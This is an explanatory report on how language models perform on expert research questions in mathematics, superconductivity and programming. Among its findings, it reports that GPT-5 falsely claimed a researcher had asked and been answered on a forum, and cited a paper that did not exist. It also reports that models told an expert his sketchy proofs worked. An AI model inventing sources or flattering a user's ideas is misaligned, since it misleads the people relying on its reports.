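A standard argument shows that *n* checks are always enough. GPT-5 wrongly answered that, up to a constant, no smaller number would suffice, and it gave several faulty proofs. It also falsely stated that one of the two researchers had asked this question on an online forum for theoretical computer scientists and received the answer *n*.

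When the researchers challenged it, GPT-5 produced a correct and elegant proof that at least *n*/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. Guruswami and Gopalan then found, without GPT-5, a method that needs exactly that number. They thought they had settled a question that had interested them for years, but Noga Alon of Princeton had published the same answer nearly three years earlier, with the same proof that GPT-5 gave.

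A new session with GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper and the number of the relevant theorem. The comparison is imperfect because the model version was different and the researchers already knew about the paper, but the question was also different. The original question was what the minimum number of checks is, while the new one was whether GPT-5 Pro knew anything about the problem. When asked for a solution, a model can reproduce an argument from memory without indicating that somebody else found it. It therefore seems sensible to ask for existing literature separately, before asking for a proof.

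### Precise and sketchy questions from the same expert

Poole-Dayan and colleagues kept the question the same and varied who seemed to be asking it. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at the Collège de France and Cambridge, instead describes how GPT-5 responded to different kinds of questions from one expert, in his contribution to Bubeck and colleagues' collection.

GPT-5 often helped him find a definition or observation that he suspected was already in the literature. It solved small, well-defined subproblems in seconds and explained why some of his fairly precise ideas could not work. When he asked open-ended questions or offered a sketchy idea for a proof, both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro tended to reply that the idea worked and then fill in details that turned out to be wrong when checked. This may be partly because a sketch is harder to refute than a precise claim, which can be tested against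 a counterexample.

In one project, Gowers wanted to know whether a certain set of functions was compact, which roughly means that any infinite sequence of them has a subsequence that converges to a limit in the set. GPT-5 gave a proof in 22 seconds, using a lemma he had never heard of. He confirmed online that the lemma existed, and estimated that GPT-5 had saved him one to three hours.

However, a precise question did not guarantee a correct answer. After a student pointed out that his condition was too strict, Gowers asked about a looser one, and GPT-5 wrongly replied that the set was no longer compact. He accepted its counterexample and began to doubt it only while writing his account. GPT-5 Pro then gave a convincing proof that the set was compact after all, but one step relied on a result that it didn't spell out. When he asked for details, it cited a paper that did not exist. After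 he complained, it cited a real paper that contained exactly the result he needed, but gave the wrong authors' names.

Someone who could not follow the mathematics would have been very unlikely to get past either error. These are one person's impressions, and Gowers did not count how often each kind of question succeeded. His expertise did, however, stay the same throughout.

### Screening 700 open problems

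In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) count failures as well as successes. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that generates and checks proofs, on the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. Aletheia's checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them.

| Verdict | Answers |
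|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct, with a solution already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new, at least in part | 4 |

In five of the nine cases with an earlier solution, Aletheia found that solution itself. In the other four, it worked out an answer, and people later discovered the earlier solution. Secondary accounts differ on how many solutions were new. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, report five new solutions and eight old ones, while Feng and colleagues' February 2026 revision reports four and nine. Feng and colleagues had at one stage counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they found more earlier work, not because of errors in the mathematics.

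Searching for earlier solutions took longer than any other part of the project. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have realised that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Aletheia's solution to problem 652 cited a 1992 theorem that Feng and colleagues could not find. A 1998 paper contains a similar theorem with different exponents, and the proof works once the exponents are corrected.

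Feng and colleagues call it "subconscious plagiarism" when a model reproduces an argument from its training data without attribution, as GPT-5 did with Alon's proof. They read Aletheia's reasoning for the four rediscovered solutions and saw no sign that it had copied them from a paper, though this does not rule out that it reproduced them from its training data.

Success rates were also low in a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. The Decoder reports that 1% to 2% succeeded, mostly on easier problems. But there were a great many attempts, and according to Scientific American, AI tools helped get about 100 problems marked as solved between October 2025 and February 2026, mainly through literature search.

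Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, started a public register of this work. In the final data, from 30 June 2026, Jiang and colleagues counted 84 records of AI-assisted literature searches, covering 77 problems. The register includes partial, incorrect and unverified results, so 77 is not the number of rediscovered solutions. It also doesn't give the total number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

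### What a failed search is worth

After the October search, Bloom, Tao and others began to report unsuccessful searches on the problem pages. Bubeck and colleagues describe such a report as a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. Several episodes suggest that it is very weak evidence.

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to Erdős problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a chat model. They believed this was the first time a language model had, by itself, solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that another user replied within hours that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Aletheia had already identified an earlier solution that month, but Feng and colleagues had not yet published their results.

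First Proof is a set of ten problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published. The organisers tried the problems on language models beforehand to check that the answers weren't in the training data. According to Scientific American, a partial proof of one problem soon turned up in an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, who had contributed the problem. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a curated collection of research problems, dropped a question from an earlier version because the answer was already in the literature.

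The nine old solutions from the December screening give a rough idea of how much GPT-5 missed in October. Judging by the problem numbers, all or nearly all nine problems were already on Bloom's site in October, so GPT-5 had probably searched for their solutions without finding them. If so, it found 10 of at least 19 existing solutions, or about half at best.

The chance that a solution exists in the first place matters just as much. Tao's register has 86 records of results that AI produced largely by itself with no comparable literature known beforehand. Such literature turned up afterwards for 25 of them, or 29%. Suppose, then, that a newly solved problem has a 30% chance of an earlier solution, and that a search finds an existing solution half the time. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance of an earlier solution is

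(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) = 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18%.

A search that found 90% of existing solutions would lower this chance to 4%. If an ordinary problem on the list has perhaps a 3% chance of a hidden solution, even the weaker search lowers it to about 1.5%. A failed search is therefore least reassuring when a model has just solved a problem easily, because other people may have found it easy too. Repeating the search with the same model probably helps less than this calculation implies, since the model is likely to miss the same papers again.

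GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős Problem #728 in January 2026, and a forum member with a good record of finding earlier solutions looked for one without success. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as solved with no prior literature found, and appropriately cautions that such literature may still exist. Some earlier solutions may be impossible to find by any search. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that people had already discovered all the apparently new solutions but didn't consider them important enough to publish.

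### Now that models prove open problems themselves

Weil's claim was false in October 2025, but OpenAI's models have since solved major open problems. In May 2026 one of them disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof aimed at the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof constructs a flow whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a proposed resolution. They note that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, called the problem "apparently" settled that month but had not yet evaluated the proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, from about 4,000 attempted problems.

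Progress on the Erdős problems was just as abrupt. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 problems still open in August 2026, which Bloom had picked for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other models solved none. By the end of October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) noted that OpenAI's release had solved many of the 68 at once.

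People who only want to know whether a statement is true can now ask a model to prove it, even if no paper contains a proof. If the model writes the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step, they don't need to be able to judge the argument. They still need to check that the Lean version of the statement matches what they meant.

This could help people with little training, who were already getting results on the Erdős problems. Bloom told Quanta Magazine he was surprised that, before the unit distance result, hobbyists and undergraduates using public models had produced most of the new solutions. Price, one of these hobbyists, left college before finishing and says he can't verify the solutions he obtains. He has new chatbot sessions check them, and Barreto helps him find mathematicians willing to look. Other people don't seek out mathematicians, and Bloom sees papers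 of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read.

Jiang and colleagues point out that a Lean check does not show that a result is new. Anyone who wants to credit earlier work or build on it still has to find the papers, and better provers may make this harder. A model that can easily prove a theorem has less need to look it up, so its users may more often do what Guruswami and Gopalan did and correctly prove a result without knowing that someone else had already published it.

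## Physicists grading answers about superconductors

Judging an answer about high-temperature superconductors takes someone who knows most of the literature. There is rarely a proof to check, and the field has four decades of partly conflicting experiments and several competing theories. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) brought together twelve specialists, who wrote 67 questions for six AI systems. Nine experts then graded the answers without knowing which system wrote each one.

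The systems answered two years ago, in December 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. The experts' comments remain more useful, because they describe what a specialist finds missing from an answer that looks complete.

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance when it is cold enough. Cuprates, a family of ceramics containing copper and oxygen, can do this at temperatures up to about −140 °C, much higher than the limit for traditional superconductors. Physicists discovered superconductivity in cuprates in 1986 and still disagree about its cause.

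### How the experts tested the systems

The experts chose 15 review articles. Guo and colleagues collected the papers that these articles cite and added 28 more recent ones, for a total of 3,279. A language model classified them as theoretical or experimental based on their titles and abstracts, and the team kept the 1,726 experimental papers.

Four of the systems could search the web: ChatGPT with GPT-4o, the answer engine Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5. The other two based their answers on the 1,726 papers. One was NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions about documents the user uploads. The team built the other around Gemini 1.5 Flash so that the system could show figures from the papers alongside its text.

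The experts scored each answer 0 (bad), 1 (OK) or 2 (good) on four qualities: balance between competing views, completeness, brevity and evidence. NotebookLM came first on balance, completeness and evidence.

Accounts of NotebookLM's brevity conflict. Guo and colleagues describe a marginal lead, but Venugopalan and Kim, who both worked on the study, call it the least succinct of the six in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (2026). Their account seems more likely. In one example, the prompt asked for a concise answer, but NotebookLM described three perspectives and analysed how they relate before it reached the heading for the concise answer.

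### A number, a survey and a dispute

All six systems did well on questions with a well-defined answer. One such question was at what doping level the Lifshitz transition occurs in LSCO, a cuprate containing lanthanum and strontium. Doping changes a material's composition to give it more or fewer mobile charges. Roughly speaking, the Lifshitz transition is the point at which those charges switch from behaving like positive charges to behaving like electrons. Every system gave a usable number, and the two document-grounded systems gave more context. The question names the material, the transition and the quantity, which leaves little room for a generic answer.

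The systems did much worse when the experts asked for the evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point. This is a doping level at which the material would change phase at absolute zero. Nobody can cool a sample that far, so physicists look for traces of the change at temperatures they can reach. The experts expected ten lines of evidence, including electrical resistance that rises linearly with temperature, a peak in the heat capacity, a jump in the number of charge carriers and kinks in ultrasound measurements.

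The best answers covered only a few of the ten points on the experts' list. NotebookLM's summary had four points, and one of them, a limit on how fast electrons scatter, was not on the list. The systems missed key papers in the collection, but those papers never mention quantum critical points. A paper can report a kink in ultrasound measurements of a cuprate without naming the theory that the kink supports. A specialist will make the connection, but software that looks for passages resembling the question may never retrieve the paper.

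This failure happened even though the people asking knew the subject about as well as anyone could. Their expertise did let them see that most of the list was missing. A student would probably not have noticed, because the four points given were sensible and had references.

Another question concerned how electrons pair up in cuprates, which they must do for the material to superconduct. In "s-wave" pairing the strength is much the same in all directions, while in "d-wave" pairing it varies and disappears in some of them. NotebookLM correctly reported that most of the evidence supports d-wave pairing, but Guo and colleagues found several faults in the rest of its answer:

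- It cited early evidence for s-wave pairing in cuprates doped with extra electrons. Later papers in the collection had overturned this evidence, but NotebookLM presented the question as still open.
- It attributed a finding about pairing to neutron scattering, a technique that cannot measure pairing symmetry. None of the papers it had been using mentioned neutron scattering.
- Two of its references were about materials other than cuprates.

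The web systems often cited popular articles and unreviewed preprints, and sometimes repeated theorists' speculation without a caveat. According to Guo and colleagues, the systems also tended to sound authoritative whether or not a claim was well established, which makes small errors hard for non-experts to notice.

No system could properly read a figure. Only Perplexity and the custom system regularly showed images, and Perplexity's included artistic renderings from presentations. The custom system showed real data, but it chose figures largely by their captions. One question was about the size of vortices, the small whirlpools of current that form where a magnetic field enters a superconductor. The experts wanted a particular microscope image with a scale bar showing that a vortex is about 10 nanometres across, but neither system found it.

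The experts graded only first replies. Several noticed that answers improved when they asked follow-up questions, which helps users who know what to ask next.

### Did the papers make the difference?

Guo and colleagues conclude that grounding answers in the experimental literature improved them. NotebookLM's results fit this conclusion, but the team gave it more than the papers. They told it to assume that the reader had a PhD in physics, to summarise the major points of view, to prefer experiments to theories and to give numerical results for each perspective. They also gave it a glossary of materials and technical terms. An answer written to these instructions would probably score well for balance even without the papers.

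The custom system is a useful comparison because it used the same papers and had similar but less detailed instructions. It was also supposed to offer different points of view to a reader with a physics PhD. The table gives p-values comparing each document-grounded system with each web system. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems were equally good, and researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

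| Compared with | NotebookLM, completeness | Custom system, completeness | NotebookLM, evidence | Custom system, evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | <0.001 | 0.61 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Perplexity | <0.001 | 0.62 | 0.036 | 0.005 |
| Claude | <0.001 | 0.21 | <0.001 | 0.002 |
| Gemini | 0.033 | 0.14 | 0.012 | 0.030 |

The custom system did not differ significantly from any of the web systems on completeness. It differed from all four on evidence, and was almost certainly worse than three of them. NotebookLM's lead over the custom system on evidence has a p-value of about 0.0000002, compared with 0.011 for its lead over ChatGPT. All the systems had the same number of grades, so the much smaller p-value means the custom system must have scored below ChatGPT. The same reasoning puts it below Perplexity and Gemini but above Claude.

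This is hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' summary that both document-grounded systems gave better-supported answers than the web systems. The custom system's clearest success was on balance, which its instructions asked for and where it significantly beat Perplexity and Claude. Guo and colleagues attribute its weaker text answers to its simple method of finding passages. If they are right, a good collection of papers helps only when the software finds the relevant passages.

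There are two other reasons for caution. Both document-grounded systems came from Google, where several of the researchers worked. The experts didn't see the systems' names, but NotebookLM tended to number perspectives, which may have made its answers recognisable. The web systems also had access to fewer papers, as Venugopalan and Kim report that only 765 of the 1,726 experimental papers (44%) were open access.

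In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) found that access can matter a great deal in a different field. They had two coding agents, programs that let a chat model operate a computer, search for papers on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. A human review had found 102 such papers. Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found 42 of them without a university library login and 82 with one. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, found 15 without the login and 79 with it. The login opened subscription journals and also got the agents past websites that had blocked them, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

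To isolate the effect of the papers, researchers need to test the same model with and without them. *OpenScholar* (2024) did this with GPT-4o on 100 computer science questions. Experts wrote a checklist of points for each answer, and another language model did the scoring. GPT-4o scored 45.0 from memory, 52.4 when it also received passages from a large collection of papers, and 57.7 with the full OpenScholar method, which searches more thoroughly and has the model criticise and revise its draft. The passages therefore added 7.4 points and the full method another 5.3. Part of the gain may come from better referencing, because general qualities such as length and citations made up 40% of the score.

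Scientists' preferences changed even more. Researchers with at least three years' experience wrote answers to another 108 questions, taking 56 minutes on average. Sixteen scientists then compared these with the models' answers. They preferred GPT-4o's answers to the human ones 32% of the time without the OpenScholar method and 70% of the time with it, according to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026). For a smaller model that the team had trained for the task, the figure was 51%.

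These results look much better than those of Guo and colleagues, but the standard was lower. An answer that one researcher writes in an hour may well leave out several points that a panel of twelve would list. OpenScholar's developers caution that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature (Nature Asia, 2026).

### What newer models still get wrong

Al Kalbani and colleagues ran the closest thing to a repeat of the superconductor test with recent models. In the summer of 2026 they gave Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM all 102 Spanish plume papers and the same instructions, and had each tool write a synthesis on ten themes. Two experts rated the syntheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. The experts were David Schultz, who had led the human review of the same papers, and Alexandra Anderson-Frey, a specialist in severe storms who had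 not worked on that review.

| Quality and rater | NotebookLM | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Schultz | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Accuracy, Anderson-Frey | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Insight, Schultz | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Insight, Anderson-Frey | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Both experts rated every tool higher for accuracy than for insight. Schultz clearly preferred Claude Code, while Anderson-Frey saw almost no difference between the tools. Each tool ran only once, so the study can't support a ranking. The instructions may also have lowered the insight scores, since they penalised unsupported statements and included no request for interpretation.

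Several of the faults resemble those from 2024. The tools still had trouble telling whether a paper was about the topic. Of the 102 papers, 84 mention the Spanish plume only in passing, but Codex classified 79% of these as substantial discussions, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. All three recognised the 18 papers that do discuss it at length.

The tools also overstated agreement. They were told not to call anything a consensus unless the papers demonstrated it, yet NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus". One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the papers do, but the 1968 paper that first described the phenomenon says the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer. A reader who checked the citations would have found papers that supported the wrong description, so they would have had to know the field's history to notice the error.

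Quotations were more reliable, at least from Codex and Claude Code. When the researchers had each tool build a database with a supporting quotation for each paper, every quotation from these two matched the source word for word. NotebookLM changed the wording in 7 of 101 quotations. In its synthesis, it also attributed a sentence from a referee's comments on a manuscript to the published article.

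*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) compared the papers that models chose with those that researchers chose for eight projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc working on the topic listed the most important papers and wrote a short description of the background and goal. Students from outside the project then gave this description to three AI tools from mid-2025.

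The researchers chose 194 papers. ChatGPT Deep Research, which runs many searches before it answers, found 18 of them, ChatGPT-4o found 17 and Gemini found 11. The true overlap was probably somewhat larger, because a paper counted as a match only if the researcher and the model also put it in the same category, such as "review" or "recent". Many of the other suggestions were useful. The researchers rejected only 13% of Deep Research's list as irrelevant, compared with 38% of ChatGPT-4o's and 48% of Gemini's. Hell and colleagues suggest that the models chose papers that closely matched the keywords in the project description, while the researchers also chose foundational work and papers from neighbouring fields.

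They repeated one project, on a theory of the early universe, with ChatGPT Pro 5.5 in July 2026. Among the mid-2025 models' suggestions that the researchers had not listed themselves, 64% were real papers with at least one wrong detail, such as the author or title, and 3% did not exist. ChatGPT Pro 5.5 made no such errors, but it found only 4 of the researcher's 14 chosen papers, the same number as ChatGPT-4o. Both models suggested only cosmology papers, while the researcher had also chosen basic work in field theory. One project is too few to show a trend, and another expert might have chosen differently.

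Newer models can do very well when they assess one paper at a time. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with specialists on 24 papers about microbes and cancer. Counting GPT-5 as one of the experts left overall agreement unchanged, but counting Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered it significantly. The models also agreed with one another more than the experts did, so asking several models the same question may make the answer seem more settled than it is.

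### Counting what a field believes

In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tried to use a language model to measure what most researchers think causes superconductivity, which is disputed. They started with 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year, nearly 18,000 papers. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, read each abstract and scored how strongly it supported each of nine possible causes, from 0 for "not relevant" to 5 for "fully supportive". It found support for at least one cause in 5,446 papers.

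The broad picture matches the field's history. Early papers mostly explain superconductivity by electron–phonon coupling, in which vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. After cuprates were discovered, papers offer several competing explanations, and magnetic fluctuations become prominent. The model also linked magnetic explanations with neutron scattering, an established way to study magnetism.

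Cheng and colleagues tested the method by rewording the instructions and abstracts, varying the randomness of the output and using different models. The pattern of scores stayed much the same, with the largest differences between models. However, they used only 50 randomly chosen papers. Since about 30% of the full set supported any of the nine causes, only around 15 of the 50 would have. All the models came from OpenAI, so they may make the same mistakes. Stable scores can still be wrong, so a stronger test would compare them with experts' scores for the same abstracts.

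A more basic limitation, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method does not fully separate what researchers measured from how they interpreted it. If a team measures a magnetic signal and suggests in the abstract that magnetism causes superconductivity, the paper may count as support for the magnetic explanation even if the measurement fits other explanations equally well.

The result also depends on how much each paper counts. In one analysis, Cheng and colleagues multiplied each score by the paper's citations and by e^(−0.05 × (2026 − *t*)), where *t* is the year the research technique was introduced. This second factor is 0.61 for a technique from 2016 and 0.14 for one from 1986, so the newer technique counts about 4.5 times as much. If the rate were 0.02 instead of 0.05, the newer technique would count only 1.8 times as much.

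This weighting shifted support in the cuprate papers towards charge density waves, which are regular patterns in how electrons are distributed. For superconductors made of a single element, such as lead, it shifted support away from electron–phonon coupling. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such shifts can reveal emerging reinterpretations. For the elements, the shift more likely arose because physicists settled on electron–phonon coupling decades ago, using techniques that the formula now gives less weight because of their age.

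## Programmers asking about libraries and code repositories

Programmers can check many answers by running the code, which physicists asking about superconductors can't do. If a chat model makes up a function, the program stops with an error message, and even a beginner can see that something is wrong. But a test run does not reveal every mistake, because code that depends on an outdated component with a known security flaw may still run without errors.

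Most programs use *libraries*, collections of ready-made code that other people maintain. Libraries change between versions, so an answer that was correct two years ago may be wrong today. Programmers also ask about *repositories*, which hold a project's source code and the history of its changes. Answers to these questions often depend on how several files work together.

### Where programmers look for answers

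Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, runs a large annual survey. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents search online for answers and 70% ask an AI agent. For specific answers, 72% of respondents named colleagues as a source, 63% the code and 60% documentation. Many programmers evidently use AI alongside older sources.

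Stack Overflow reports that 64% of people visit the site less often for simple questions, while 16% visit more often to check the source of an AI answer. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that new questions fell from about 183,000 a month in 2020 to at most 18,239 a month in 2025, and attributes the fall to coding assistants.

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 48% of respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Only 6.6% trust it for many tasks including important decisions, and 12% don't trust it for most of their work. Stack Overflow reports that 87% now have some level of trust, up from 31% in 2025, but the question's wording changed between the two surveys, and the 87% includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks.

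Programmers who develop with AI most often use it to generate code in areas they already know (67%). Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that respondents choose to take part in the survey and that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see it, so it probably overstates how many people still read answers written by humans.

### Questions from after the training cutoff

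*Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) tested chat models on real questions from Stack Overflow. Its dataset, StackRepoQA, has 1,318 questions with accepted answers, matched to 134 open-source Java projects. In a typical question, a programmer is trying to store data in a Cassandra database from a web service built with the DropWizard toolkit. The programmer pastes in the code and the error message and asks what the problem is.

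The team tested 482 of the questions on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from mid-2024. Both models answered from memory, and each then graded every answer from 1 to 10 against the accepted one. In a further test, Claude had access to the project's code.

| Model and set-up | Questions from before the cutoff | Questions from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from memory | 6.97 | 5.97 |
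| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from memory | 6.59 | 5.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the code | 7.00 | 5.68 |

Both models scored about a point lower on questions posted after their training cutoffs. Alebachew and colleagues conclude that much of the models' success on older questions comes from memorisation, since the training data probably included Stack Overflow's answers. They also found replies that repeated accepted answers almost word for word.

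Some of the examples are weaker evidence than they seem. In a reply about WireMock, a tool that imitates web services for testing, the model used the distinctive phrase "Stateful Behaviour" from the accepted answer. But the phrase is also the title of a page in WireMock's documentation, so the model could have learned it there. Another reply repeated the advice to replace the Java type `int` with `Integer`, which many experienced Java programmers would suggest because an `int` cannot hold an empty value.

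The newer questions may also be harder. They were posted between spring 2024 and early April 2025, when many programmers were already taking their simple questions to chat models. The questions that still reached Stack Overflow were probably more difficult on average, which would lower the scores even if the models had memorised nothing. Newer questions are also more likely to involve library versions whose documentation came out after the cutoff. In that case the models lack the documentation, rather than a memorised answer.

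Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same questions to a model with a later cutoff. If it did as well on the 2024 and 2025 questions as on the older ones, difficulty could not explain the drop. Until someone does this, memorisation plausibly explains part of the drop, but its share is unknown. Either way, someone asking about a recent problem should expect a worse answer than the average score suggests.

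Scores depend on which model is judging, so a 7 can't be read as "70% correct". For questions about the matched projects, Claude gave its own answers an average of 5.88, while GPT-4o gave the same answers 7.21. That difference is larger than the drop at the cutoff but doesn't explain it, because the same judges graded old and new questions. Two software engineers also graded 30 of the answers, and the model's grades agreed with theirs about as well as theirs did with each other.

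Alebachew and colleagues informally observed that the models scored well on questions about concepts or how to call a function, but badly on questions about configuration. Configuration problems often depend on details of one person's set-up that are in neither the training data nor the project's code.

### Two ways to find the right code

Access to the code raised Claude's score by 0.24 points on the newer questions and by 0.41 on the older ones. If a lack of project knowledge were the main problem with the newer questions, the code should have helped more with those. One possible reason it didn't is that the software retrieved the wrong parts of the code.

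The team tried two methods. In *file retrieval*, an ordinary document-grounded method, software picks the five files or fragments that most resemble the question. *Graph retrieval* uses a database of connections between parts of the program, such as which function calls which and which class is a special case of another. The model writes queries to this database, for example to list everything that calls a particular function.

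When Claude was instructed to rely only on what it retrieved, it scored 5.66 with files, 6.12 with the graph and 6.11 with both. Connections between pieces of code can matter more than their resemblance to the question. Suppose a shop's programmer asks why orders disappear after customers save them. File retrieval returns files that mention orders and saving, but the fault is in `purgeExpired`, a function that the saving function calls and whose text doesn't resemble the question. Graph retrieval can find it by following the call. The physicists' document-grounded systems had a similar problem with papers that never mention quantum critical points.

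Some questions in the collection turned out to be unrelated to the project the team had matched them to. The two methods scored almost the same on these, 5.46 and 5.49. Since the project had no relevant code for these questions, this supports the idea that the graph helped on other questions by finding relevant code.

The paper gives two different scores for the models when they could combine both methods with their own knowledge, 6.07 in the text and 6.95 in a table. The figure in the text probably covers both models, because the judges' separate scores for Claude (6.45 and 7.45) and GPT-4o (4.78 and 5.61) average 6.07. Claude's scores alone average 6.95.

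GPT-4o averaged 6.93 on these questions from memory and only about 5.2 with the code. Retrieval helped Claude a little and made GPT-4o much worse, although Alebachew and colleagues summarise it as an improvement. They suggest that Claude was better at writing database queries, and warn that irrelevant code can distract a model even when the relevant code is also present.

Another comparison may be flawed. Alebachew and colleagues say that models did worse when told to ignore their own knowledge and use only the code, and treat this as further evidence of memorisation. Claude scored 6.11 with the code alone and 6.54 from memory. But the 6.54 is an average from two judges, while the 6.11 comes from the tests of separate retrieval methods, which apparently had only one. If that judge was Claude, the 6.11 should be compared with the 5.88 that Claude gave its own answers from memory, which would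 mean it did slightly better with the code alone.

### Old and invented version numbers

Each release of a library has a version number, such as 2.31.0, and programmers often specify which release their program needs. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published a study of whether models choose sensible releases. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow. In the main test, the models had to write code and note a version number beside each line that loads a library.

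The versions the models named were old, even relative to each model's training cutoff. Their median release date was 9 months before the cutoff for Kimi K2.5, the shortest lag, and 31 months before it for Qwen3.5, the longest. Both are open models from China. The lag for GPT-5.4 was about 16 months.

The difference between Kimi and Qwen3.5 comes almost entirely from their cutoffs. Kimi's median version dates from July 2023 and Qwen3.5's from June 2023, but the study gives their cutoffs as April 2024 and January 2026. The researchers got both cutoffs by asking the models, which is not very reliable. The figure for GPT-5.4 is probably a better guide because it uses a published cutoff.

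Wang and colleagues suggest that models favour old versions because these have had more time to spread through documentation and other people's projects. A release from shortly before the training cutoff hardly appears in the training data. Models also name the same few versions repeatedly. The library `requests` has more than 50 published versions, but 75% of the answers that specified one gave 2.31.0. The test may exaggerate the lag, since three quarters of the questions were from 2020 to 2022 and an old question can call for an old version.

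The researchers found 2,998 version numbers, about 11% of all library mentions, that matched no release on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. Like the birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 made up for Kalai, 2,757 of these were wrong but in the right format for the library. Several models specified version 4.8.0 of `opencv-python`, an image-processing library whose real releases have a fourth part, as in 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76.

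Six models also named version 2.2.5 of `numpy`, which came out in April 2025, after their supposed training cutoffs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models extrapolated from earlier version numbers. But four of the six cutoffs again came from the models' own answers, so those models may have been trained on newer data than their answers indicated.

An invented version number is easy to catch because the installation fails. Conflicts between real versions also caused many failures. When the researchers installed the libraries under Python 3.12 and checked the code against them without running it, between 20% and 63% of each model's answers passed, with GPT-5.4 doing best. Some old releases failed because they rely on a component that Python 3.12 removed, so someone using an older Python would have had fewer problems.

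Security flaws are harder to notice. Version 41.0.3 of the library `cryptography` installs without trouble but has seven known vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues report that 37% to 56% of answers, depending on the model, included at least one vulnerable version. This overstates the risk in ordinary use, because they chose only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability. The count also seems to include versions that the models never gave, because the researchers filled in the newest release whenever a model gave no version. That probably explains why the most common entry is Django 6.0.1, which came out in January 2026, after nearly all the models' knowledge cutoffs.

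Instructions to choose safe versions brought no meaningful improvement, but version constraints from an outside source greatly reduced the number of vulnerable choices. A programmer can get much of the same benefit by checking the library's releases on PyPI and searching a public vulnerability database for the chosen version.

### Deprecated functions, invented functions and invented packages

A *deprecated* function still exists, but the library's maintainers advise against using it and often plan to remove it. Android, for example, has deprecated `setAudioStreamType`, which specifies the kind of sound a media player is playing, in favour of `setAudioAttributes`. A model trained on years of examples with the old function may well suggest it.

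Running the code often doesn't reveal this error. He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, followed 830 deprecated functions, methods and classes in 33 Python libraries. After the maintainers announced the deprecation, 68.6% of the old calls still ran, although most of the 830 had stopped working by August 2025. They counted calls that printed warnings as working, so a programmer who reads the warnings will catch some of these cases.

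The change log, where maintainers list what is different in each release, is a more reliable check. Searching its text works better than looking for a heading, because only 38 of the 165 change logs that He and Xiao sampled had a section on deprecation. Words beginning with "deprecat" were the most common sign of a deprecation, and "instead" was also frequent. Switching to the replacement is often simple, since most replacements take the same inputs as the old function.

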